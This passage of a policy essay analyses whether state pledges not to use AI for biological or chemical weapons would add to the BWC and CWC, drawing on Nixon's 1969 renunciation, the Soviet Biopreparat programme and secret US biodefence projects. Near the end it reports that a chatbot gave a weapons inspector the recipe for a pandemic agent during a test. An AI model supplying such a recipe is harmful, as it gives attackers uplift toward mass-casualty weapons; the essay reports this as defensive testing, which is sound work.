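On a narrow reading, a state that uses AI to design a toxin, but keeps only the file, has not breached Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. The article concerns agents and toxins, a file is neither, and development starts when someone tries to make the toxin. The review conferences have extended the ban to "components" of agents, but a description of a molecule is not obviously a component.

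The broader reading seems better. An aircraft company that had drawn the wings would say it was developing an aircraft. Members also undertook in Article I to exclude the possibility of these weapons ever being used, which fits badly with letting a government keep a library of designs for them. If the hostile purpose were proved, most governments would probably call the design work a violation. But a government could still credibly make the narrow argument, and the BWC has no court or inspectorate to reject it.

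It is harder to argue that a pledge would add to the CWC. In a 2024 submission to the OPCW, *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, University of Bradford researchers Crowley and Dando read the convention's ban on development as covering associated research "by implication". The CWC's ban on military preparations would also cover some planning and design that the BWC might miss.

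Pledge A leaves the same gap as the treaties because it uses their verbs. Pledge B closes the gap by naming research and design. The commitment that James Lewis described would do the same for biological weapons.

Naming research explicitly is probably the most useful thing a pledge could add for a BWC member, and it will matter more if AI and laboratory automation shorten the time between a finished design and a finished substance. At present, a file of untested designs is a long way from a weapon. If that changed, a government could stay within the narrow reading for years and still be close to having an arsenal. However, naming research would not solve the old problem of judging intent. Under Pledge B, a laboratory director would know that designing weapons on a computer is forbidden, but a foreign observer would have no better way to recognise such work.

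### Incapacitating chemicals and the police

Everyone accepts that the CWC's exception for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" covers tear gas. Governments have argued for years about whether it also covers chemicals that act on the central nervous system and make people unconscious, sedated or confused.

The argument stems from the Moscow theatre siege of October 2002, when Chechen separatists held about 900 people hostage. Russian special forces filled the building with a secret chemical agent, apparently made from derivatives of the anaesthetic fentanyl, and then stormed it. They shot the hostage-takers and freed most of the hostages, but by Crowley and Dando's count the chemical killed more than 120 hostages.

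In December 2021 CWC members voted 85 to 10 to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), under which using such chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". China, Iran and Russia were among those against. According to ANI's *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, the US State Department said that it had long worried about countries concealing offensive work behind the exemption, and that the vote had effectively ended it.

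That was too optimistic. Crowley and Dando point out that the decision does not define a chemical acting on the central nervous system. It applies only to aerosols and does not cover chemicals that affect the body in other ways. Two days before the vote, China, Iran, Russia and Syria had also said in a joint statement that the decision could have no legal effect on members' rights and obligations. So a government that used a generative chemistry model to look for a new incapacitating agent for its police could still claim, with some support, to be acting within the CWC.

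Pledge A would not affect such a project, because it covers only what the conventions ban, and the dispute is about what they ban. Pledge B would end the project. This would be a small concession for most of the 85 governments but a significant one for Russia or China, so other governments would learn more from that concession than from anything else in the pledge.

States have already made unilateral statements about incapacitating chemicals, and these are a closer precedent for a disavowal than the US-China statement on nuclear launch decisions. Russia, which opposed the 2021 decision, gives the best account of them in its *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021). The paper cites "as a positive example" the 2013 declarations by Germany and Switzerland that their national laws allow only riot-control agents for law enforcement. It also acknowledges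 that the United States has said officially since 2013 that it does not develop, produce, stockpile or use incapacitating chemicals.

Russia then accused the United States of continuing anyway, citing a 2018 American patent for bullets filled with incapacitating substances. A patent is poor evidence of a state programme, since private inventors also take out patents. Still, the exchange suggests what would follow pledge B. An adversary would cite every paper, patent and grant that seemed to contradict the pledge, and the government would have to explain each one or ignore the charge.

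### States outside the treaties, and people inside them

The redundancy objection applies only to states that belong to both conventions. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and Syria, among others, are outside at least one of them. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, probably bans such states from using these weapons in war, but it is much less clear that it bans them from developing or stockpiling the weapons. Even pledge A would be a new commitment for them.

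Making a pledge would also be easier than joining a convention. A government that stays out of the CWC because it doesn't want foreign inspectors could make any of the three pledges without admitting them. An outsider might therefore be willing to pledge, but the lack of inspections would give others just as much reason to discount its word. And since the pledges cover only AI, an outsider that kept one could go on making weapons by older methods.

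The conventions work through national law inside each state. The 2006 review conference called on BWC members to pass laws, including criminal laws, that apply on their territory, anywhere under their control, and to their citizens abroad where their constitutions allow it. A contractor who makes a biological weapon for a defence ministry should therefore already be committing a crime. But laws differ, and some countries have passed very little legislation. The laws also tend to describe substances and weapons, so a contractor who runs a design model may not think they apply to him.

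A head of government can reach these people more directly by ordering ministries to obey the pledge and write it into their contracts. For a laboratory director, an order that names AI and research is easier to follow than a treaty article from 1972. This domestic benefit depends on the order, not on whether foreign governments believe the pledge. If a president announces the pledge and nobody changes the rules for procurement and research approval, the laboratories may carry on as before.

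Pledge B includes a minister for a similar reason. BWC members have encouraged one another to designate a national focal point to coordinate and to answer letters from abroad. Each CWC member has a national authority that deals with the OPCW. Neither has to vouch personally that no forbidden work is going on. A minister who has to give parliament that assurance each year has a motive to ask officials awkward questions first, and officials who mislead the minister take a risk of their own. The arrangement fails if the minister can't see the most secret programmes, and it means little in a country whose parliament does not question ministers.

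### When a declaration binds in law

In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled on cases that Australia and New Zealand had each brought to stop French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear. During that year French leaders said in various ways that the next series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The president's office issued a communiqué in June, the embassy in Wellington sent a note, the president spoke at a press conference in July, and the foreign and defence ministers made similar statements in the autumn, after the hearings had ended.

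The embassy's note said that the tests would be the last of their kind "in the normal course of events", which sounded like an escape clause, and on 1 November New Zealand's prime minister said that nothing France had said amounted to an assurance. The Court disagreed in its judgment in the New Zealand case, ICJ (1974). It held that France's statements, taken together, created a binding obligation to the whole world.

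The Court required publicity and an intention to be bound, but little else. No other state has to accept the promise, reply to it or give anything in return, and a spoken promise is as binding as a written one. France had always denied that any law obliged it to stop testing, but the Court thought this made no difference. However, it added that a promise limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively. It then found, by nine votes to six, that New Zealand's claim no longer had any object.

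The ruling was also convenient for the Court. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the two judgments, notes that the Court chose not to address whether the tests were illegal, and that France might well have ignored a ruling against it. The Court has since applied the doctrine more sparingly. In 1986, in disputes between Nicaragua and the United States and between Burkina Faso and Mali, it found no sign that the statements before it were meant as legal undertakings.

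The International Law Commission (2006), a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, collected the rules in ten Guiding Principles. These are guidance rather than a treaty, but they can serve as a test for pledge B.

Whether a pledge binds a state depends first on who makes it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries because of the office they hold, while other officials need authority in the field concerned. A president could therefore make pledge B binding, but a treasury secretary who described it in a television interview probably could not, unless his government had authorised him to make it.

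The declaration must also be clear and specific. Pledge B is fairly clear and specific because it names the bodies and stages of work it covers. Its weak points are the terms "artificial intelligence", which has no agreed legal definition, and "weapons", whose meaning depends on purpose. Under the Commission's principles, any doubt about scope leads to a restrictive reading, which favours the state that made the pledge. If a defence laboratory designed a toxin to test a detector, and it was unclear whether this was weapons research, the restrictive reading would allow it, even though a suspicious neighbouring state would most want clarity in such cases.

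Intention is the hardest part of the test. Most governments would describe pledge B as political, and a court would look at the text, the circumstances and how other states reacted. The five permanent members of the Security Council gave formal assurances about nuclear weapons in April 1995, and states without such weapons questioned whether these were binding. The Commission thought the content of the statements justified the scepticism. A government that wanted to be bound could avoid the problem by adding one sentence: "We regard this undertaking as legally binding." Other governments could take a refusal to add it as a sign that the government did not intend to be bound.

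A binding pledge would be harder for a later government to drop than an ordinary policy. A state may not revoke such a pledge arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the pledge says about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Pledge B has no withdrawal clause, which would make revoking it harder to justify. Reliance would be difficult to show, except perhaps by a state that had made a matching pledge in return. A later government that discovered a rival secretly using AI to develop biological or chemical weapons would certainly claim that circumstances had changed, but the two conventions would still forbid it to develop such weapons itself.

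None of this gives anyone the power to enforce the pledge. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States, China and Russia do not accept it in general. In January 1974, months before the judgment, France withdrew from one of the treaties on which New Zealand had based its case. For the largest powers, a legally binding pledge would chiefly mean that a violation broke the pledge as well as a convention, and that it breached an obligation owed to every state, including those outside the conventions.

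### Naming AI without narrowing the ban

The OPCW's dispute of 2021 gives some support to the fear that a reference to AI would make the older ban look narrower. The sponsors of the decision thought they were clarifying an existing rule, and Crowley and Dando agree that it introduced no new prohibition. But the Russian Federation argued that the decision would "inevitably lead to new obligations" and should instead be an amendment, which each state would have to ratify. It also warned that undefined terms would let any member accuse any other. The attempt to clarify the rule left Russia, a large military power, and several other states on record as denying that the rule existed.

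A BWC member that doubted whether Article I covers AI design could use a pledge in the same way. It would argue that the pledging states had accepted a new obligation, that it had not, and that its own programme was therefore lawful. The 2006 and 2016 reviews make this a bad argument, but it might still delay a diplomatic response.

The remedy is to add a "without prejudice" clause, a standard provision that leaves existing rights and duties unchanged. BWC members agreed to similar language in 2006, stating that nothing in the convention limits or detracts from obligations under the older Geneva Protocol. In the sample pledges, the clause could read: "This pledge is without prejudice to our obligations under the two conventions, which apply whatever tools are used, and it does not imply that any other method is permitted."

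With this sentence attached, no one could cite the pledge as evidence that using AI to develop these weapons had previously been lawful. The sentence would do less for public understanding, because news reports would quote the promise about AI and leave the sentence out. It would also make pledge A look odd, since the state would promise something and then confirm that it was already obliged to do it. The sentence would suit pledge B better, because that pledge's wording on research and police chemicals goes beyond what all members accept as law.

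The clause preserving treaty obligations does not work for a state outside the conventions, because that state has none to preserve. Egypt or Israel would need to promise not to develop the weapons by any method, and could then mention AI as one example.

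## The US renunciation of 1969 and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. No treaty yet banned possessing them, so the United States was giving up weapons it could lawfully keep, whereas a member of the Biological Weapons Convention that pledges today not to use AI to develop them is forgoing something already prohibited. Nixon's announcement is still the closest precedent for a unilateral pledge of this kind, and the Soviet response is the best evidence of how a rival might react to one.

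### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent the detailed order to government departments the same day. Under its terms, which appear in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States renounced all biological warfare, whether lethal or incapacitating, even in retaliation. Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept a stock to deter others. He also exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

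The United States would continue biological research for defence. In public, Nixon gave immunisation and safety measures as examples. Kissinger added in a secret order that the new policy "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents that scientists had to understand to plan defences. So from the start, the government's idea of defensive research was broader than the public's.

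Nixon's announcement also left out toxins, poisons that living organisms make but that cannot reproduce. His order had just set different rules for chemical and biological weapons, and toxins could plausibly count as either. The army would have to destroy its stock if toxins were biological, but could keep it for retaliation if they were chemical. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, collects the declassified papers in which officials debated the question. The stock was fairly small, with 23,000 cartridges of one lethal toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating one. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, thought toxins were chemicals because they don't replicate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of developing and stockpiling them, whether bacteria produced them or chemists synthesised them.

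In February 1970 Nixon extended the 1969 renunciation to toxins, however they were made. He renounced stockpiling them, producing them for operational use and using them in retaliation, and again kept only defensive research.

An AI pledge could run into the same problem of definition. The word "biological" had seemed clear in November 1969, but by the end of December the White House had ordered a study of what to do about toxins. "Artificial intelligence" is vaguer, and a laboratory that wanted to continue a design project could describe its software as ordinary statistics. Nixon solved the toxin problem by renouncing toxins however they were produced, and the BWC later did the same. A pledge not to use AI can't disregard the method in this way, because the method is what it restricts.

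### Why he did it

*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how the administration reached the two decisions and some of their unintended consequences. The declassified papers point to several motives. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the weapons programmes, already heightened by the Vietnam War, to grow. A panel of presidential science advisers recommended renouncing biological weapons and destroying the stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

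Nixon also wanted credit for the renunciation. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on it to make the point that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved as much.

Officials may have had another reason to play down the weapons' military value. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale, so he thinks Nixon was partly trying to persuade other governments, misleadingly, that the weapons weren't worth the effort. The two motives are compatible, since a weapon that adds little to a nuclear arsenal could still appeal to a country without one.

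Nixon could suggest that biological weapons were useless, but a president who renounced the use of AI to develop them might imply that AI was useful enough for that work to need renouncing.

### What the United States could show

Nixon's promise was credible mainly because the government followed it with actions that outsiders could see. In July 1970 Laird reported plans to destroy every biological agent, toxin and associated weapon, including 220 pounds of anthrax. He also planned to cut biological research from around $20 million a year to $10 million, and to transfer the army laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas to the health department. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, dates the end of the destruction to mid-1971 in his slides for the University of Maryland (2013). American and foreign journalists watched the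 disposal (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

DuBridge had urged the White House to publicise the destruction so that people would keep believing in the policy. Officials also tried to limit secrecy in the remaining defensive work. In their first annual review, in February 1971, they identified only one subject that might need secrecy, the characteristics of warning systems, because an enemy could use that information to evade detection.

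In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the CIA had kept a small store of agents and toxins in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. According to Wampler, it included 100 grams of anthrax. In 1970 a defence secretary could have told Congress the truth about the army's stocks while knowing nothing about the CIA's. The minister named in pledge B could face the same problem.

### The treaty that followed

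The renunciation removed an obstacle to a treaty. The United States had opposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1967 and 1968, but Nixon now endorsed the principles of Britain's draft for one. Having given up the weapons, the United States had good reason to want others to do the same. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, and the two governments then negotiated the final text. According to the University of Maryland slides, they removed the British draft's ban on research and its verification system. Their bargain therefore left the gap on research that pledge B would fill.

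The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972. When it ratified in 1975, it claimed to have no biological weapons, but it had been working on them since about 1928 and had just begun a large expansion.

Zilinskas describes the Soviet programme as small and unproductive in the late 1960s. Some Soviet officials thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, much as their American counterparts did. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued that genetic engineering could revive the programme. Several scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed said Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons themselves. He wanted money for molecular biology, in which Soviet science had fallen far behind, and he knew the military could get it.

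The Soviet leadership approved the new programme in a secret decree in 1971. According to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a second decree in 1973 founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that provided the programme's industrial cover. Relying partly on a defector's account, she puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Many Biopreparat sites also made medicines and veterinary products, which gave them a legitimate reason to own the equipment.

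The programme also used biodefence as cover. New recruits were told that their work was civilian science. Staff with a higher clearance were told that it was military but meant only to defend the country against an aggressive American programme, and only those at the next level were told that it was offensive. According to Leitenberg's slides, 30 of the 4,200 staff at one institute had the clearance for offensive work. One senior scientist later scoffed at the idea that his colleagues hadn't understood what they were doing. Even so, an inspector who questioned staff at random would mostly have met people who had officially been told that their research was legitimate.

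### Did Moscow believe Nixon?

In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, led a small delegation to the former American weapons laboratories, which the US government was converting for cancer research. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained at a press conference that the visit had been superficial. Nicholas Wade, who covered the visit for *Science*, wondered whether the delegation suspected that offensive research was continuing.

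Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings where officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. This shows only what the KGB wanted the scientists to think. According to Leitenberg, the officers never presented any evidence to Biopreparat's scientists. Zilinskas believes that the heads of the intelligence services must have known the American programme had ended but did not necessarily pass this on, since military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to help win funding for weapons.

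Zilinskas also describes published material that could have fed Soviet suspicions. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article on weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would almost always have signalled official approval, so Soviet officers might have assumed this one had it too. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals claimed that America had long been working on genetic weapons, and cited Pentagon budget documents as proof. Their article appeared six years after the decree, so it can't explain the original decision. It does suggest that open budgets can be used to support accusations, even if they reassure neutral observers.

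The United States had also deliberately encouraged this suspicion. From the mid-1960s, American intelligence used double agents to pass the Soviet Union false information about US chemical and biological weapons. For about a year and a half after Nixon announced the renunciation, the operation was also used to convince Moscow that the United States secretly still had an offensive biological programme. Leitenberg traces the operation's end to mid-1971, when the FBI described it to a group at the State Department and one listener alerted the National Security Council.

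How much damage this did is disputed. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas are harsher. Their history of the Soviet programme calls the operation "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. A newspaper account of the same book, Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), reports that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing so.

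However, Leitenberg found no trace of the operation in the available Politburo documents or in any account of Ovchinnikov's proposal, and no informant had heard of it. That isn't conclusive, because the main Russian archives remain closed. The false messages also reached Moscow during the period when it decided to expand the programme, so they could have influenced the decision. But Ovchinnikov wanted laboratories and the general in charge wanted to save his programme, so both had reasons to support expansion without the American double agent's messages. The deception probably made the expansion easier to justify, but there is little evidence that it was the cause.

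Wampler adds that the revelations about the CIA's hidden stocks probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They came out four years after the decree, so at most they helped sustain the programme.

### How the programme came to light

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the BWC and destroying détente. Between 1986 and 1988 a Soviet health official presented the meat explanation at BWC meetings in Geneva and then in the United States. Meselson, who had advised Kissinger in 1969, at first considered it plausible. After the Soviet collapse he led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind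 of the laboratory.

Even an outbreak that killed dozens of people in a large city did not settle the matter for more than a decade. Western governments' understanding changed when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in May 1990, hoping to resolve the problem without publicity. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered the official reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told Alibek he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek defected in 1992.

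By then some of the physical evidence was gone. According to Leitenberg's slides, the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and filling lines as early as November 1986, because the CWC negotiations had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors. The ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, and advanced research continued. Fear of inspection therefore affected stocks and machinery, which inspectors could find, much more than research.

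Mikhail Gorbachev's role is unclear. He told Western leaders that he didn't know about a programme, and later that there wasn't one. Internal papers in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show the leadership debating the cover-up, and in May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum describing the programme. Smithson, citing Alibek, writes that in 1987 Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan for new weapons. In either case, Western leaders could not rely on his assurances as evidence about the programme.

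### Yeltsin's admission and the failed visits

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC. In April he ordered the programme to end. But the military kept its institutes running and their work secret, and Yeltsin never dismissed the senior officers he had promised to remove. He complained that his own deputies couldn't find out what was happening. James Goodby, an American ambassador, concluded that Yeltsin "didn't run his own government". The University of Maryland slides suggest that he was either never serious or entirely incompetent.

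In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a statement on mutual visits, which diplomats call the trilateral process. Russia acknowledged the violation and promised access to both its civilian and military laboratories. Visits between 1992 and 1994 confirmed what the two Western governments had suspected, but foreign inspectors never got into the military institutes.

Russian negotiators stopped the process with demands that sounded reasonable. They wanted to agree on definitions and detailed rules before any visits to military sites, arguing that the lack of them had led to false accusations. They also insisted on reciprocity, which the statement had promised but Britain had opposed from the start. They asked to see American military medical laboratories overseas, a request that anticipated Russia's later complaints about laboratories in Ukraine. The process had ended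 by 1996. Vladimir Putin later withdrew Yeltsin's admission, and Russia has since maintained that the Soviet Union only ever did defensive research.

### What a pledge about AI could give up

In 1970 the United States had anthrax to destroy and a factory to hand over. A government that renounces AI weapons design has no comparable physical stock to give up. It could delete a model trained for weapons work, but outsiders could not tell whether it had kept a copy. It would have good reasons to keep most of its other models, since a model that can be used to design a toxin may also help design a vaccine. A BWC member also could not publicly delete a weapons model without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

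A state that pledged not to use AI for such weapons could still offer some evidence, such as cancelled contracts, a published research budget or visits to defence laboratories. These resemble the weaker steps the United States took after 1969. Petrovsky saw a weapons laboratory during its conversion and was unimpressed, so a tour of a computing centre would be unlikely to persuade an equally suspicious government.

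A secret programme might also be harder to discover. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and caused a fatal outbreak, yet no senior insider defected for about 18 years. A team that designed weapons only on computers could be far smaller and would release no spores. It would eventually have to make and test the weapons, which would give other governments a better chance of noticing.

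The Soviet case suggests that none of the three sample pledges would have constrained Moscow much. It signed the BWC while breaking it, and would presumably have signed pledge A just as readily. The minister in pledge B would have had nothing to fear from the Soviet parliament, which approved whatever the party gave it. Pledge C's yearly list would not have been much of an obstacle either, since in the late 1980s Soviet officials filed returns under the BWC claiming to have only a defensive programme.

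None of this makes Nixon's decision a mistake. The United States gave up weapons it didn't think it needed, and most countries have since joined the treaty that followed. But the pledge bound only the country that made it, and it didn't limit how dangerous the results of defensive research could be. Of the three sample pledges, only C would set such a limit.

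## The secret US biodefence projects disclosed in 2001

Kissinger's 1969 order let American scientists study the offensive side of biological weapons as far as defence required, without defining that limit. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed three secret projects that copied, or were about to copy, steps a hostile state would take to build such weapons. The article appeared in the New York Times on 4 September, a week before the attacks on New York and Washington.

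Specialists call this work threat characterisation, or threat assessment. It is biodefence research that studies, and sometimes makes, a dangerous agent or device to learn what an attacker could do. Most biodefence, such as buying masks, is very different and doesn't lead anyone to suspect a government of aggression. But pledge C would restrict threat characterisation, and outsiders would still argue about it under pledge B, so the three projects are a good test of both pledges.

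### What the projects did

Clear Vision was a CIA project begun in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed bombs for spreading germs, and it wanted to know how well they worked. CIA officers could not find one to buy, so the agency had a replica built. Battelle, an Ohio research contractor, tested the replica with a harmless substitute for germs. Intelligence officials stressed that the replica had no fuse and could not have served as a weapon.

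In Project Bacchus, staff of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether a terrorist or a hostile government could do the same. They also wanted to know whether buying the equipment, building the plant or running it would reveal what they were doing, according to Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. The plant made only harmless substitutes for biological weapons agents.

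Jefferson was a broad programme of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the dispute concerned one plan within it. Russian scientists had published an account of a genetically modified anthrax strain. The Pentagon was vaccinating its troops against anthrax and wanted to know whether the American vaccine would protect against the new strain. Russia promised a sample but didn't send one, so the agency planned to make the strain itself.

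According to some later accounts, that strain had already been made by September 2001. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke denied that it had been made on the day the article appeared, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), and said that legal reviews were continuing. Leitenberg dates the final approval to mid-October. He adds that the army's medical research institute had earlier declined to repeat the Russian work because doing so might violate the BWC.

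### Were they lawful?

Officials defended the projects by pointing to their purpose. Article I lets members keep agents in types and quantities justified for protection, and the government's lawyers concluded that the work was defensive. This argument is strongest for Jefferson, because somebody else had already reported the strain, the amount would be small, and the test concerned a vaccine that soldiers were receiving. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark checks each project against the wording of Article I and finds the officials' reading probably the fairer one, though he has some doubts about any military effort to make anthrax harder to vaccinate against.

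Clear Vision is harder to defend, because the convention's exception for protective purposes covers agents but not weapons or means of delivery. It bans any that are "designed" to use agents for hostile purposes. Enemark argues that this word describes the object and not its owner's plans, just as a rifle used to stir paint is still a rifle. James Leonard, who led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, has explained that the drafters never meant to allow delivery devices for defence. Otherwise a country could have built all the components of a weapon and called them protective.

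When government experts reviewed the finished project, a State Department official took this strict view, which another official summed up as "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb". The CIA disagreed and ended the project in 2000 with the argument unsettled. American law may have encouraged the agency, since the federal statute on biological weapons exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes and Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not.

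The critics' argument seems stronger. The paragraph covers equipment and means of delivery as well as weapons, so it could apply to the replica even if, as the CIA could argue, a bomb without a fuse is not a weapon. A replica accurate enough to show how the original spreads germs also shares the original's most important feature. The case against Bacchus is less clear. The plant made small amounts of a harmless substance, which suggests a peaceful purpose, but Enemark considers its legality "at best questionable" because the equipment could have made a real biological agent.

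Leonard told Miller and colleagues that work on microbes or munitions could be justified, depending on the details, and that the projects as they described them were "foolish, but not illegal". He objected to the secrecy. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, was harsher. Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that she called the official reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

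### What the government had not told anyone

None of the projects appeared in the yearly returns the United States filed under the BWC. Leitenberg found that the returns covered only some of the Defense Department's biodefence work and none of the CIA's or the Energy Department's. The form covers facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence, and he thinks officials were relying on that phrase. The omission was damaging because the United States had held up its returns as a standard for other countries. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, says that if Iran had done the same work in secret, the US government would almost certainly have accused it of a violation.

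The White House wasn't well informed either. It learned of Clear Vision after work had begun, and the Pentagon never reported the germ factory to it. Officials told Miller and colleagues that nobody had briefed President Clinton on any of the projects.

Pledge B would have covered Battelle because it names contractors, but it does not name intelligence agencies. The CIA's earlier concealment of toxins showed that a defence minister may know very little about what these agencies do. A better draft would add the agencies and make the head of government answerable.

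Other governments said little in public, partly because of the attacks of 11 September. Germany and Australia defended the American programme at the BWC talks in Geneva, and only Iran and China criticised it, mildly. Allied officials privately told Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a scientist who campaigned for a stronger treaty, that sympathy for the United States had kept them from showing their anger. Her essay *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) describes the projects as damaging to the ban on biological weapons.

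A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. Leonard predicted that arguable violations would become big issues only if some party raised them for unrelated reasons. Russia has since done so as part of its campaign over laboratories in Ukraine.

### The same experiment, twice

In the 1980s two American critics, Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto, reviewed 329 biotechnology projects that the Pentagon had funded and picked out the 86 that looked most offensive. They judged that 23 could help someone make an agent that defeats vaccines. Any biodefence manager would reply that you have to know what might defeat a vaccine before you can rely on it. Leitenberg repeatedly asked how the two had decided what counted as offensive and never got a detailed answer.

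Leitenberg also traces one genetic technique, widely used to make vaccines, through the old Soviet weapons programme, the present defensive programmes of Russia, Britain and the United States, and civilian medicine. Ken Alibek, the Soviet defector, said that one project using it at a Siberian institute had served weapons development, but the institute said it had been making a vaccine. American army scientists had used closely related methods to make vaccines, and Leitenberg concludes that the two claims alone can't establish the project's purpose.

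As early as 1970 he had concluded that an expert could perhaps tell offensive from defensive research, but mainly by relying on existing beliefs about the country doing it. He admits that this reasoning is circular, but governments also use it. In 2005, for example, the US State Department cited published Chinese military studies of how germs behave in air in assessing that China kept part of an offensive capability. Enemark points out that a new American biodefence centre was planning to work on similar subjects. One of its deputy directors had listed its tasks, from acquiring and growing agents to dispersing them, and the list would have suited a weapons programme equally well.

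American analysts face the same difficulty today with China. According to a reading list from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of a US weapons laboratory, Al Mauroni and Glen Cross argue that open sources do not prove China has an active offensive programme, but that its leaders could turn its extensive dual-use research towards weapons if they chose.

### AI in biodefence

Governments are now under pressure to use more AI in biodefence. In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private body of former senior US policymakers, launched a programme of technology priorities. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the sixteenth. According to HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*, this was the first addition since the launch and followed a public meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.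 The Commission wants federal investment in AI for spotting and diagnosing disease, developing medicines and vaccines, tracing the source of an attack, testing AI models, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants AI used in defence because, it says, language models can now give "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process" and design tools can predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. These capabilities are also reasons to worry about AI being used in attacks.

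A state could do much of what the Commission asks under any of the sample pledges. For example, it could use a program to find outbreaks in hospital records, because the program doesn't design anything. Pledge B also allows vaccine design, since nobody would call a vaccine a weapon. Under pledge C, a project to design a weakened live virus would go on the yearly list because the virus is a biological agent, but a project to design a harmless protein that trains the immune system probably would not.

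Predicting how a pathogen will evolve is a harder case. Flu vaccine makers must choose strains months before the season starts, and a model that forecasts the virus's next changes could help them choose well. But a forecast of the changes that would let a virus escape immunity also describes a more dangerous virus. Pledge C bans designing such a virus and does not specify whether a forecast counts as a design. A drafter could exempt predictions of natural change, but a laboratory that wanted to evade the pledge would then call its designs predictions.

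Testing whether an AI model would help an attacker requires asking it what an attacker would ask. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a building beside the White House to brief officials. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that the tubes held the unassembled ingredients of a pandemic agent, and that Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. Like Bacchus, his test had a defensive aim, but it examined what an attacker could do with AI rather than with commercial equipment.

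Such testing has since become routine government work. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research institute RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the federal government's ability to test AI models for national security weaknesses while at the US standards institute.

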